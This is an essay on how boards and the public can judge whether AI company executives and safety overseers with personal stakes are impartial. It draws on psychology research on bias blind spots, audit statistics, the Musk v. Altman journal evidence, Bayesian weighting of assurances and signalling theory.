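Not all such bias is harmful. A safety reviewer who demands more evidence to call a model safe than to call it dangerous is biased by this definition, and many people would want her to be. But a founder with a strong sense of mission might think it right to give her colleagues the benefit of the doubt, or to keep believing in the project when the evidence is mixed. If someone asks whether she is biased, she may say no because she thinks she has reasoned as a good person should. Asking whether she would feel disloyal for concluding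 that the model was unsafe might get a more useful answer.

The studies looked at ordinary people's beliefs, not decisions by people with money or careers at stake. But they suggest that people with moral motives can sometimes report a bias that people with selfish motives would miss or deny.

### Professionals who judge for a living

Training and professional duty may not give people a more realistic view of themselves. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners from 21 countries, whose work includes comparing evidence such as fingerprints. Seventy-one percent saw bias as a concern in forensic science, 52 percent in their own field and 26 percent in their own judgements. So at least a quarter of the examiners thought bias was a concern in their field but not in their own work.

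About 71 percent of the examiners also believed that they could reduce bias by conscious effort. Trying did not eliminate bias among the agents who were asked for impartial valuations, or among the forensic experts who scored offenders in favour of whoever had hired them. An examiner who trusts in effort may also see little need for precautions such as blinding.

In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Mental Health Assessment*, Zapf, Kukucka and colleagues put similar questions to 1,099 mental health professionals who evaluate people for courts, and found the same blind spot and the same faith in willpower. More experienced evaluators were less likely to see bias as a concern in their own judgements. Experience may have made them more impartial, but it may only have made them more confident, because evaluators rarely learn afterwards whether a stake affected a particular judgement.

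Doctors have a financial conflict closer to the founder's. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, asked 105 trainee physicians about gifts and promotions from drug companies. Sixty-one percent said these did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent thought other physicians were equally unaffected.

Judges have an explicit duty to be impartial. *Judicial Decision making and Bias* (2009) reports that 36 judges at an educational conference rated their ability to avoid racial prejudice in their decisions compared with the other judges there. Thirty-five put themselves in the top half, and 18 in the top quarter.

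The same research also offers judges some encouragement. In one experiment, the researchers flashed race-related words at judges too briefly for them to notice, and then asked them about juvenile defendants. Judges whose results on a test of automatic associations showed a strong preference for white people were somewhat harsher after seeing words associated with black people. In another, a written case openly stated the defendant's race, and most judges guessed what the researchers were studying. White judges then treated black and white defendants about equally, whatever their test results. (Among black judges, those whose results showed a preference for black people were more lenient towards a black defendant, so awareness did not remove every difference.)

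The researchers concluded that judges can compensate for a bias if they want to and are clearly warned about it. They worried that judges who think they already do this well will not try. They also could not tell whether judges make the same effort in a busy courtroom as they did in front of researchers.

An AI executive may have a clear warning of bias too, since she knows she owns shares in the company. But a judge comparing two similar defendants can correct herself fairly simply by treating them alike. The executive has no second case to compare with her own, so she has to guess how much more reassuring the test results look to her than they should.

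Scientists show the same tendency in a milder form. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) gave researchers across Sweden a list of rules for good research practice, including openness about commercial interests. Of 10,906 who compared themselves with others in their field, about 44 percent said they followed the rules more closely, 55 percent about the same, and fewer than 1 percent less closely. When comparing fields, 29 percent thought researchers in their own field behaved better than those in others, and only 8 percent thought they behaved worse.

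Most of these researchers did not claim to be better than their colleagues, so it is wrong to say that scientists in general think they are unusually ethical. But almost nobody admitted to being worse, which is suspicious. Only a third of those invited took part, and people with poor habits may have been less willing to answer questions about ethics, but that alone could hardly explain such a lopsided result. The same lopsidedness might well appear if someone asked the staff of each AI company which company was the most careful.

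### Using a fair procedure unfairly

People often support a claim to be impartial by pointing to the procedure they followed. In experiments that began in 1997, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested how well following a procedure shows that someone is impartial. Each student had to assign one task to themselves and another to a participant they would never meet. One task offered a chance to win tickets for a prize draw, and the other was dull and offered no reward. The other participant would think that chance had decided the assignment. Most students gave themselves the better task, though very few said afterwards that this had been the most moral way to decide.

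The researchers then gave other students a coin and a note saying that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin. The students decided alone, and about half flipped the coin. Of those who did, between 85 and 90 percent ended up with the better task, depending on the study.

A fair coin should have given the better task to about half of the students who flipped it. If 100 students flipped and every winner kept the better task, then 35 to 40 of the roughly 50 losers must have taken it anyway. Even so, students who flipped the coin and took the better task tended to rate their decision as more moral than did students who took it without flipping.

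Some students might have waited to see how the coin landed before deciding what heads meant. In a later study, Batson and colleagues labelled the sides of the coin to rule this out, but most students who flipped still took the better task. The bias disappeared when students made the decision in front of a mirror, which presumably made it harder to ignore the gap between their standards and their conduct. The experiments were small, so the effect of the mirror is less certain than the main result, which Batson's group found several times.

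Batson called this moral hypocrisy, meaning a wish to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices of being moral. The students could appear moral to themselves as well as to others, because they had flipped the coin. Nobody could have identified the cheats from their answers, because a student who won fairly would also have reported flipping the coin and getting the better task.

A company can use an outside safety review in the same way. The executive commissions one, intending to take it seriously. If it is favourable, she releases the model, and if it isn't, she decides that the reviewers misunderstood the product and releases it anyway. Either way, she can truthfully tell her board that she sought an independent opinion. The review is evidence of her impartiality only if a bad result could have stopped the release.

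### People who really are above average

Claiming to be less biased than others is not in itself a sign of error, because some people are less biased, and some of those who make the claim must be right. Several of the surveyed judges, for instance, were surely better than their colleagues at avoiding prejudice.

Tappin and McKay (2017), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on moral traits, such as honesty and fairness, and on traits related to sociability and competence. People know far more about themselves than about the average person, which can justify some difference between the ratings. Tappin and McKay estimated how much and counted only the rest as irrational. Nearly everyone still inflated their moral qualities, and by more than they inflated their other qualities. The result depends on how much difference one thinks is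 justified, and it cannot show which of the 270 were unusually moral.

When a trait is vague, several people can also be right to call themselves above average. One judge may think that avoiding prejudice means following sentencing guidelines exactly, while another thinks it means paying close attention to each defendant's circumstances. Each could be above average by her own definition. This makes their claims more reasonable, but less useful to a listener with a particular definition in mind.

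The judges' answers give a rough idea of how informative such claims are. If the 36 judges were comparing themselves with one another, only 18 could be in the top half, so at most 18 of the 35 who claimed to be there were right, or 51 percent. Picking a judge at random would have done almost as well. The claim to be in the top quarter might have been more informative, since fewer judges made it. At most 9 of those 18 judges could have been right, twice the rate among all 36. But nobody checked whether the better judges were the ones who made the claim.

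Intelligence does not help to identify who is right when they claim to be impartial. Richard West and colleagues (2012) found no sign that people with greater cognitive ability have a smaller bias blind spot. A founder's brilliance may be a reason to trust her technical judgement, but not what she says about her own bias.

A founder may be right that she is less biased than her rivals, but that does not show she is impartial. Some agents in the valuation experiments must have favoured their clients less than others did, yet many of these less biased agents would still have given a different figure if they had worked for the other side.

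## Checking a stated motive against conduct, records and other people

Someone who doubts a founder's claim that she is impartial can ask people who have worked with her, look at how she decided similar cases, and read what she wrote at the time.

### Traits that other people judge better

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, tested whether each person is the best judge of their own personality, as many psychologists used to assume. In the study, 165 volunteers rated their own traits. Four friends and up to four strangers also rated each volunteer.

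To find out who was right, Vazire needed a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the volunteers. WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tasks. The volunteers took an IQ test and joined a group discussion with no leader, so the researchers could see who took charge. Each volunteer also gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their body, while a stern experimenter filmed them. Coders later watched the films for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements.

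Vazire summarises the results in the essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010). People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. They and their friends were equally accurate about talkativeness and assertiveness, and the friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity.

In Vazire's explanation, accuracy depends on how easily others can see a trait and how much people want to have it. Anxiety is largely hidden, so anxious people have evidence of it that their friends lack. Talkativeness is easy to see and few people mind how talkative they are, so people and their friends judge it about equally well. Intelligence also shows in what people say and do, but people care so much about being intelligent that they can't judge their own intelligence impartially. Their friends have less evidence but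 also less reason to misjudge it.

In this respect impartiality is more like intelligence than anxiety, because it is flattering to claim and others can see it to some extent in whom a person's decisions favour. By Vazire's reasoning, an executive's colleagues should judge her impartiality better than she does, although the study did not test that trait.

They can see it only to some extent, though. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) point out in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* that dishonesty is easier to hide than a lack of compassion, because an observer has to know the truth to recognise a lie. Similarly, an observer has to know what the evidence justified to recognise a biased decision. A colleague who read the same test results as the executive may know this, but an old friend from university won't, however well he knows her.

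Friends can also be useful judges even if they aren't neutral. In Vazire's research, friends and relatives rated people even more favorably than people rated themselves, but their ratings were still better at telling the most intelligent and creative people from the least. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire says that people's own ratings on such traits had almost no relationship to reality, because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves.

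Suppose three safety evaluators would score 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 for fairness if anyone could measure it. Their colleagues rate them 7, 8 and 9, and the evaluators rate themselves 8, 5 and 7. The colleagues' ratings are too high by two points on average, but they put the evaluators in the right order. The evaluators' own ratings are too high by only about 0.7 points on average, but they are useless for choosing between the evaluators because they put the least fair one first. So a board learns little from hearing an executive's colleagues call her "very fair" until it knows what colleagues usually say about other executives.

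Later work suggests that outsiders' advantage varies from trait to trait. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, gave ability tests to 448 teenagers and collected ratings from them and their peers. Both the teenagers and their peers could judge creativity, which Vazire's volunteers had judged less accurately than their friends did. Among the 14-year-olds, only peers could judge verbal intelligence.

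People close to someone describe that person's everyday conduct about as accurately, overall, as the person does. Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008) compared both accounts with snippets of sound recorded by a device that participants wore for four days. Participants knew better how much they argued, while those close to them knew better how often they attended class. An executive's colleagues can therefore add to her account of herself, but their account can't simply replace hers.

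### Agreement about moral character

Researchers have no equivalent of an IQ test for moral character, so they mostly study whether people agree about a person's character. Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014), in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, had students and other adults rate themselves on six moral traits, and had their friends, relatives or acquaintances rate them too. The ratings agreed on how moral a person was in general and on particular traits.

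Some of this agreement might come from people assuming that their friends are like themselves. If honest people tend to befriend other honest people, that assumption will often be right even if they have observed nothing about their friends' honesty. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* examined pairs who knew each other well and found that people did project their own honesty and proneness to guilt onto the other person. The pairs still agreed moderately well after the researchers adjusted for this, so they were apparently noticing real differences.

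However, people's ratings of themselves can agree with their friends' ratings and still be inaccurate, as when a dishonest man has convinced both himself and his friends that he is honest. Vazire has tried to compare ratings with recorded moral behaviour. According to a grant report on Grantome, people's reports of such behaviour "may be inaccurate", but this comes from a preliminary analysis made before the team had finished coding the recordings.

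In *What is the moral person like*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson divide impressions of 458 people into what a person and others both see, what only the person sees, and what only others see. This helps because a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. If an executive thinks she is fair and her staff do not, she may be deceiving herself, or she may have had good reasons she could not share.

### Choosing whom to ask

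People judge someone more accurately when they know them well, but less accurately and too favourably when they like them. Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that the ideal informant "knows you well, but does not particularly like you". Such informants are hard to find because people who know someone well usually like them. People also tend to choose referees who think well of them.

Informants with criticisms may not want to talk. Sun and Schwitzgebel note that even with a promise of confidentiality, informants may worry that the person they criticize will find out, or feel mean for passing judgement. If those with complaints decline to answer, the remaining answers will be too positive. A board that contacts ten former employees and hears praise from four should consider that the other six may have stayed silent because they had complaints.

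Friends may also share a person's standards. A founder who thinks it normal to cut a safety test short may have hired people who think the same, and they could sincerely call her careful. More scrupulous people may even look worse, because they notice and admit faults that others overlook. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every moral trait except obeying the law.

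Rivals have the opposite bias, because they gain if others distrust the executive. But a rival may know the industry well enough to recognise an odd decision that a friend would miss. Answers are most informative when they go against the informant's bias, such as a loyal deputy describing a release that the executive rushed, or a competitor saying that the executive held one back at a substantial loss.

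It helps to ask several people who know the executive in different roles, because each sees only part of what she does. It also helps to ask them about specific things she has done. A deputy who is asked when she last delayed a launch that the company badly wanted has to remember an occasion or admit that there wasn't one, whereas "Is she impartial?" can be answered with an opinion of her character.

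The stakes affect self-ratings as well. Sun and Schwitzgebel describe research in which people who filled in a personality questionnaire for a job application rated themselves 0.86 standard deviations fairer than people who filled it in for research. If scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant claimed to be fairer than about 80 percent of the research group. An executive who describes her own fairness to a regulator is closer to the applicants' position than to the research group's.

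### A record of twenty decisions

Conduct can be a better check than opinion because an observer can count it. Suppose the head of safety at an AI company approves or rejects each release, and says competitors' schedules do not affect her decisions. An auditor reviews her last 20 cases, all with similar safety evidence, and compares how often she approved the ten that reached her just after a rival's launch with how often she approved the other ten.

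| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a rival's launch | 8 | 2 |
| At other times | 3 | 7 |

She approved 80 percent of the cases that followed a launch and 30 percent of the others. That seems to be evidence against her claim, but the timing might have been a coincidence.

To see how unlucky, assume that launches make no difference to her. She would then have approved the same 11 cases and turned down the same nine whenever they arrived, and it would be pure chance which ten of the 20 followed a launch. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are C(20, 10), or 184,756, ways to choose ten cases from 20. The gap is at least as large as the one in her record if those ten include eight, nine or ten of the approved cases. The chance of this is

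[C(11, 8) × C(9, 2) + C(11, 9) × C(9, 1) + C(11, 10) × C(9, 0)] ÷ C(20, 10)

= (5,940 + 495 + 11) ÷ 184,756 ≈ 0.035

Chance alone would therefore produce a gap this large in this direction about 3.5 percent of the time. If the auditor would have been just as interested in fewer approvals after launches, the right figure is 7 percent.

The 3.5 percent figure measures how surprising the record would be if her claim were true. It is not the chance that her claim is true, which also depends on what else the auditor knows about her.

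The figure is also sensitive to small changes in the record. If she had turned down just one of the eight cases she approved after a launch, it would rise to 8.9 percent. And it holds only if the auditor decided to look at rivals' launches before seeing the record. If he had tried ten unrelated influences, such as the end of the financial quarter or the absence of a strict colleague, and each had a 3.5 percent chance of producing such a gap by luck, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 30 percent.

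A short record can't clear her either. Suppose launches raise her approval rate from 40 percent to 70 percent. With ten cases after launches and ten at other times, there is still about a 12 percent chance that she would approve no more of the first group than of the second. An auditor who saw such a record might well conclude, wrongly, that she had been telling the truth.

More cases would make it easier to rule out chance. If she had decided 40 cases at the same approval rates, 16 of 20 after launches and six of 20 at other times, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 550 times. With a long record, the auditor could also estimate how much weight she gave each factor, as researchers have done with people choosing homes and films. But a company may take years to make 40 major release decisions, and by then it may have changed its tests or its head of safety.

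### Other explanations for the gap

Even a very long record might mislead the auditor, because cases that follow a rival's launch may differ from the rest. Perhaps the company answers a launch by sending her small updates to existing models. Suppose she approves every small update but few new models:

| | Small updates approved | New models approved |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a rival's launch | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 |
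| At other times | 1 of 1 | 2 of 9 |

The totals are still eight of ten and three of ten, but separating updates from new models removes most of the gap. She treats updates the same whenever they arrive, and the remaining difference for new models depends on a handful of cases. Doubling the number of cases would not reveal this unless the auditor also separated the two types.

The auditor also needs to check whether the safety evidence really was similar. A rival's launch might have influenced her own ratings of the evidence too, so he would do better to have someone who doesn't know the dates rate the test results again.

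Other differences could hide a real influence instead of making a false one appear. Staff who know that she is strict in quiet periods might send her only their safest models then. She would approve most of them, and the gap would shrink even though she was still more lenient after launches. The record would also omit any models that staff withdrew before she decided.

Finally, a rival's launch might affect her decisions for a good reason. If the rival's model can already help with some dangerous task, a second such model may add less risk than it would have before that launch. She could approve the second model on those grounds without feeling any pressure to keep up. Her statement that competitors' schedules do not affect approvals would then be false, but she would not have been putting profit before safety.

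Sun and Schwitzgebel describe the same difficulty with measuring morality by conduct. Many vegetarians avoid meat for their health, so their diet shows little about their concern for animals. Researchers often take it as a sign of selfishness when participants keep money they could have donated, but in one study 47 percent of online workers said they kept a bonus mainly because they needed it. A record can show that launches and approvals go together, but to learn why, the auditor has to find out what the person who gave the approvals was thinking at the time.

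### Greg Brockman's journal

Private notes can show what someone was thinking before anybody challenged them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, kept such notes in 2017. They became evidence when another co-founder, Elon Musk, sued Brockman, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk had given about $38 million to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. He accused them of assuring him that it would stay a nonprofit while secretly planning a for-profit company.

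*Musk v. Altman*, a court order of 15 January 2026 published by FindLaw, quotes and dates the entries. In September 2017, the founders discussed how to raise more money than donors could give and who would be in control. Brockman asked himself whether Musk was the leader he would pick, and wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". On 20 September, Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others made a firm commitment. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent word that he would like to continue with it.

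Brockman wrote the most damaging entries after meetings on 6 November. He concluded that he and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public mission. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him. But he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. Days later, he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

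OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to decide the claims in its favour without a trial. She refused, partly because of the notes, which she wrote "could be read to suggest" that Brockman had intended to deceive. At that stage, the law required her to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so she was not deciding whether that reading was correct. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, went further, saying the ruling confirmed that there was "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

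The trial began in late April 2026 and ended on 18 May. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine advisory jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted their verdict. Musk had filed the case in August 2024, and a fraud claim had to be filed within three years of when he discovered the fraud or should have. The jurors could therefore reject his claims without deciding whether anyone had deceived him. The verdict did not clear Brockman of dishonesty, but no court found him dishonest on the basis of the journal.

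### What the journal shows about his motives

OpenAI complained that Musk's side had taken the entries out of context. Nobody disputed that the entries existed, and the context does change how some of them read. All the founders were considering ways to restructure OpenAI, and Musk had suggested attaching it to his car company, Tesla. Someone considering such plans would naturally ask how each would affect him financially. It is harder to think of a context that would make the remark about a lie unimportant.

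That remark can still be read two ways. Brockman may have been admitting that the assurances already given to Musk were false, or he may have been deciding not to give a firmer one because he did not want to lie. According to the order, he kept telling Musk until January 2018 that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit", which is weaker than a commitment and fits either reading.

The notes about money show that Brockman had several motives, including a wish to be rich, a wish for control and some concern about treating Musk fairly. They don't show how much each contributed to what OpenAI later did. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, 16 months after the November entries. People might have set up such a company to make billions, or to develop AI for everyone's benefit because they could not raise enough from donors.

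The journal doesn't show failed introspection either, because Brockman, unlike the shoppers with the stockings, noticed his interest in money and wrote it down. He also noticed that a promise might turn out to be a lie. If he misled Musk even though he knew his own motives, that would be ordinary dishonesty, and the experiments on self-knowledge would have little bearing on the case.

The entries may not record settled intentions either. People often write to find out what they think, and they put down ideas they later reject. Within a few days, Brockman both called it wrong to convert the nonprofit without Musk and wrote that "maybe" they should switch to a for-profit. But he described the wish for a b-corp as a "conclusion", which sounds firmer than a passing thought. When he explained the notes in court, he was interpreting words he had written more than eight years earlier, as a defendant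 with a great deal to lose. His explanation is worth considering, but the notes are better evidence of what he was thinking in 2017.

Other people's records can also help check a stated motive. In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so that others could build a closed, for-profit one. Scott was an informed outsider, and he wrote this long before the lawsuit. He could see that the plans didn't fit well with OpenAI's original purpose, but not why its leaders had made them.

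A journal is most useful for catching people who say one thing and privately think another, but it can't reveal an influence the writer never noticed. If Brockman had written only about the public good, he might still have wanted the money, and a reader would have had no way to tell. Musk's lawyers could quote Brockman's thoughts about becoming a billionaire because he candidly wrote them down. Other executives may respond to the case by keeping no journal, and anyone who takes the lack of embarrassing notes as a sign of good motives would be rewarding them for it.

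## How much a statement of good motives should change a belief

A person's journals, colleagues and past decisions rarely prove whether she is biased. Anyone who has to rely on her can only estimate how likely it is, and needs to know how much each new piece of evidence should change that estimate.

### Weighing a single statement

Suppose a board thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an overseer with a large stake is materially biased, meaning that her stake changes some of her decisions. She then tells the board, "I am impartial." Bayes' theorem gives the new odds that she is biased:

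odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if she is biased ÷ chance of the evidence if she is not)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if she is biased divided by its probability if she is not.

Suppose 95 percent of unbiased people in her position would call themselves impartial, and so would 85 percent of biased people. The likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.89. The odds that she is biased fall from 1 to 0.89, which means the probability falls from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

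The board could learn much more by having her judge the evidence again without the details that reveal her stake. Suppose 90 percent of unbiased people would reach the same decision as before, but only 30 percent of biased people would.

| Evidence (all inputs are illustrative) | If unbiased | If biased | Likelihood ratio | Chance of bias, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I am impartial" | 95% | 85% | 0.89 | 47% |
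| Does not say it | 5% | 15% | 3 | 75% |
| Passes the blind re-judgement | 90% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Fails it | 10% | 70% | 7 | 88% |

The percentages are invented, but the two figures for the statement should be close together because most people with a stake sincerely believe that it doesn't affect them. The starting point also matters. A board that began at 20 percent would end at 18 percent after the statement and 8 percent after a passed test.

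The second row needs careful interpretation. An overseer might decline to call herself impartial because she has read the research on bias, and her silence could then be a good sign. If a board is known to penalise people who don't claim to be impartial, everyone will make the claim, and it will be worthless as evidence.

### Ten colleagues who agree

Suppose ten of her colleagues each assure the board that she is impartial. If each assurance has the same likelihood ratio as her own statement, 0.89, multiplying the ten ratios gives odds of about 0.33, or a 25 percent chance of bias. The board would seem to have learned as much as it would from the blind test.

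That calculation treats the ten assurances as independent, which they aren't. The colleagues may own shares in the same company, have read the same reports and have heard the overseer explain her decisions in the same meetings. If one of them is wrong about her, the others are probably wrong for the same reason. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, often surprisingly few.

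A common formula for that smaller number is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0.5, ten colleagues are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Using 1.8 assurances in place of ten is only an approximation, but it leaves the chance of bias at about 45 percent instead of 25. Asking more colleagues hardly helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of 1 ÷ *r* for equally correlated sources, so even a thousand colleagues could not be worth more than two.

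*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the problem in AI models, which people increasingly use in panels to evaluate other models. Nine models from seven model families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent. By a rougher estimate, panels of people were about twice as independent as the models. But those people had no stake in the answers, so colleagues defending their own company could well be less independent than they were.

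People often fail to account for this kind of dependence even when they know about it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate a number from computer-generated clues. In one round, the clues from four computers were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. Some participants saw the first computer's clue directly, but the other three only after an intermediary had averaged each one with the first, so they saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those figures gives about 9.9, which is too high because it counts the first computer's clue several times.

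Participants could have undone the averaging with simple arithmetic, but many did not. On a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the typical participant scored 0.68. Raising the payment for accuracy barely changed the typical score (0.65). But in a simpler version of the task it was 0, so people can avoid the mistake when the overlap is easy to see. A board could make the overlap easier to see by asking each colleague what they personally observed and what they heard from someone else.

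### When talk is informative

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can hold her to it. Such a statement can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. Only she knows how able she is. If she would prefer the demanding job when she is able and the easy one when she is not, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it either way, she will claim to be able even if she isn't, and the company learns nothing.

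"I am impartial" is like Sally's claim in the second case. Biased and unbiased overseers both want the board to believe it.

Most situations fall between these two cases. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who wants the listener to be roughly right, but to err in her favour. They showed that she can communicate something, but only in vague terms, and that she can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

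Suppose an executive knows how safe a model is on a scale from 0 to 100, where every score was equally likely beforehand. She wants the board to think it is 10 points safer than it is, and the board knows this. If she reports an exact score, the board will subtract 10, so she will add 20, and the scores soon become meaningless. But she can credibly use two broad grades, "weak" for scores below 30 and "strong" for the rest. The board will take "weak" to mean about 15 and "strong" to mean about 65. If the true score is 20, she would like the board to believe 30. "Weak" would put the board's estimate 15 points too low and "strong" would put it 35 points too high, so she tells the truth. If she wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even two broad grades would not be credible.

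The theoretical model assumes that the executive knows the truth. If her stake has made the AI look safer to her than it is, she could share the board's interests completely, report exactly what she believes, and still mislead the board.

People are also more honest than these models assume, perhaps because many dislike lying. *A Public Dilemma* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2006) studied a television game show in which two players each chose whether to cooperate, with large sums at stake. A player's promise to cooperate was a good predictor of whether the player cooperated. *Malleable Lies* (2019) examined a similar show and found that players were less likely to cooperate when their statements were conditional or only implied cooperation. Someone who plans to break her word may prefer a statement that she can later interpret as true. A company could do this with "we take safety extremely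 seriously" but not with "we will not release this model if it fails this test".

### Admissions, promises and costly acts

A statement is more informative when the speaker would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Courts apply this idea to confessions. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Williamson. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether an agent could repeat Harris's statements there.

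The Court reasoned that even people who are not especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. But it held that this makes only the incriminating remarks more credible, not the other remarks made alongside them. It observed that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three colleagues, would have trusted none of Harris's statements. He had been caught with the drugs, so admitting his part did him little further harm, and blaming Williamson might have earned him a shorter sentence.

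In his speech at the Vatican, Olah admitted that incentives influence his own company. That admission deserves more credit than a denial would have. It does not make his assurance that people in the labs have good intentions any more credible, although the assurance may also be true. Ginsburg's point applies too, because most listeners could have guessed that AI companies face commercial pressure. He risked little by admitting it, and doing so may have made him seem more trustworthy.

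Promises are useful if outsiders can tell when someone breaks them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on commitments that the White House had obtained from them, mostly in 2023. In what the companies had published by the end of 2024, the researchers found evidence that companies had met an average of 53 percent of the requirements. For protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, the average was 17 percent. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, since most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. The low scores show that the public often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, but they don't prove that companies broke them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that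 a company has kept them.

Companies can also back up their words with costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions that will damage the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if it fails to follow through. For example, a company could stake its reputation on a public promise or pay for testing facilities in advance.

If a biased company would pay for the same facilities to improve its image, the board should not change its estimate much, however expensive they are. The best signals are actions that a biased person has more reason to avoid than an unbiased one. For example, a company that would delay a dangerous model anyway gives up little by letting an outside body delay the release, but a company that meant to release the model regardless gives up a great deal. If 40 percent of unbiased executives would agree to this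 and only 10 percent of biased ones would, agreement would lower a 50 percent chance of bias to 20 percent.

### What a motive cannot show

A personal stake in a conclusion does not make someone's arguments for it wrong. If an executive who owns shares in the company argues that a test would catch 80 percent of dangerous models, the board can examine her data and repeat her calculation. Her stake matters for what the board cannot check, such as whether she ran other tests and left them out. A board that suspects her of bias should look harder for missing evidence, but it still has to address the evidence she gave.

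The same discount applies to her critics. A campaigner whose organisation raises money by warning about AI could lose donations, colleagues and a reputation if she decided the danger was small. A safety researcher who enjoys building models has a motive to believe that building them is the best way to make them safe. A grant-maker may own shares in an AI company, or have spent years funding a theory that now looks doubtful. Since people notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, each side will probably take the other's conflicts of interest more seriously than its own.

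A founder who could become a billionaire has more money at stake than a campaigner on a salary she could earn elsewhere, though the campaigner may care more about being proved right. It also helps to know whether the opinion or the pay came first. If someone held her opinion for years before anyone paid her to hold it, the pay probably didn't cause the opinion, but it could still make her slower to change her mind.

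Distrusting everyone with a stake would leave the board with few people who know the subject. It would also throw away good information. Morris and colleagues found that people can often report fairly accurately how much weight they gave to different considerations, and an executive who says a test result worried her gives the board a reason to look at that result. Farrell and Rabin suggest starting with the ordinary meaning of a statement and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" Sometimes the answer is that it is true and she wants the listener to know.

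### The same doubt in a small and a large decision

Before a board relies on an overseer whose impartiality is uncertain, it needs to compare the loss her bias might cause with the effort and expense of checking her decision.

Suppose that after hearing her say she is impartial, the board puts the chance that she is biased at 47 percent. Bias would add 10 percentage points to the chance that she wrongly approves something. Her possible bias therefore adds 0.47 × 0.10, or 4.7 percentage points, to the chance of a wrong approval. The board could pay for an independent review, assumed for simplicity to catch every such mistake.

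| Illustrative figures | Changing a chatbot's layout | Publishing a model for anyone to download |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong approval | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected loss from her possible bias | $4,700 | $47 million |
| Cost of a review, including delay | $50,000 | $2 million |

The board should accept her word on the layout. If she is wrong, the company can change it back, and the board will have learned something about her judgement. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so if releasing it was a mistake, the loss could keep growing after the mistake becomes obvious. A review before release would be worth doing even if it caught only one mistake in ten.

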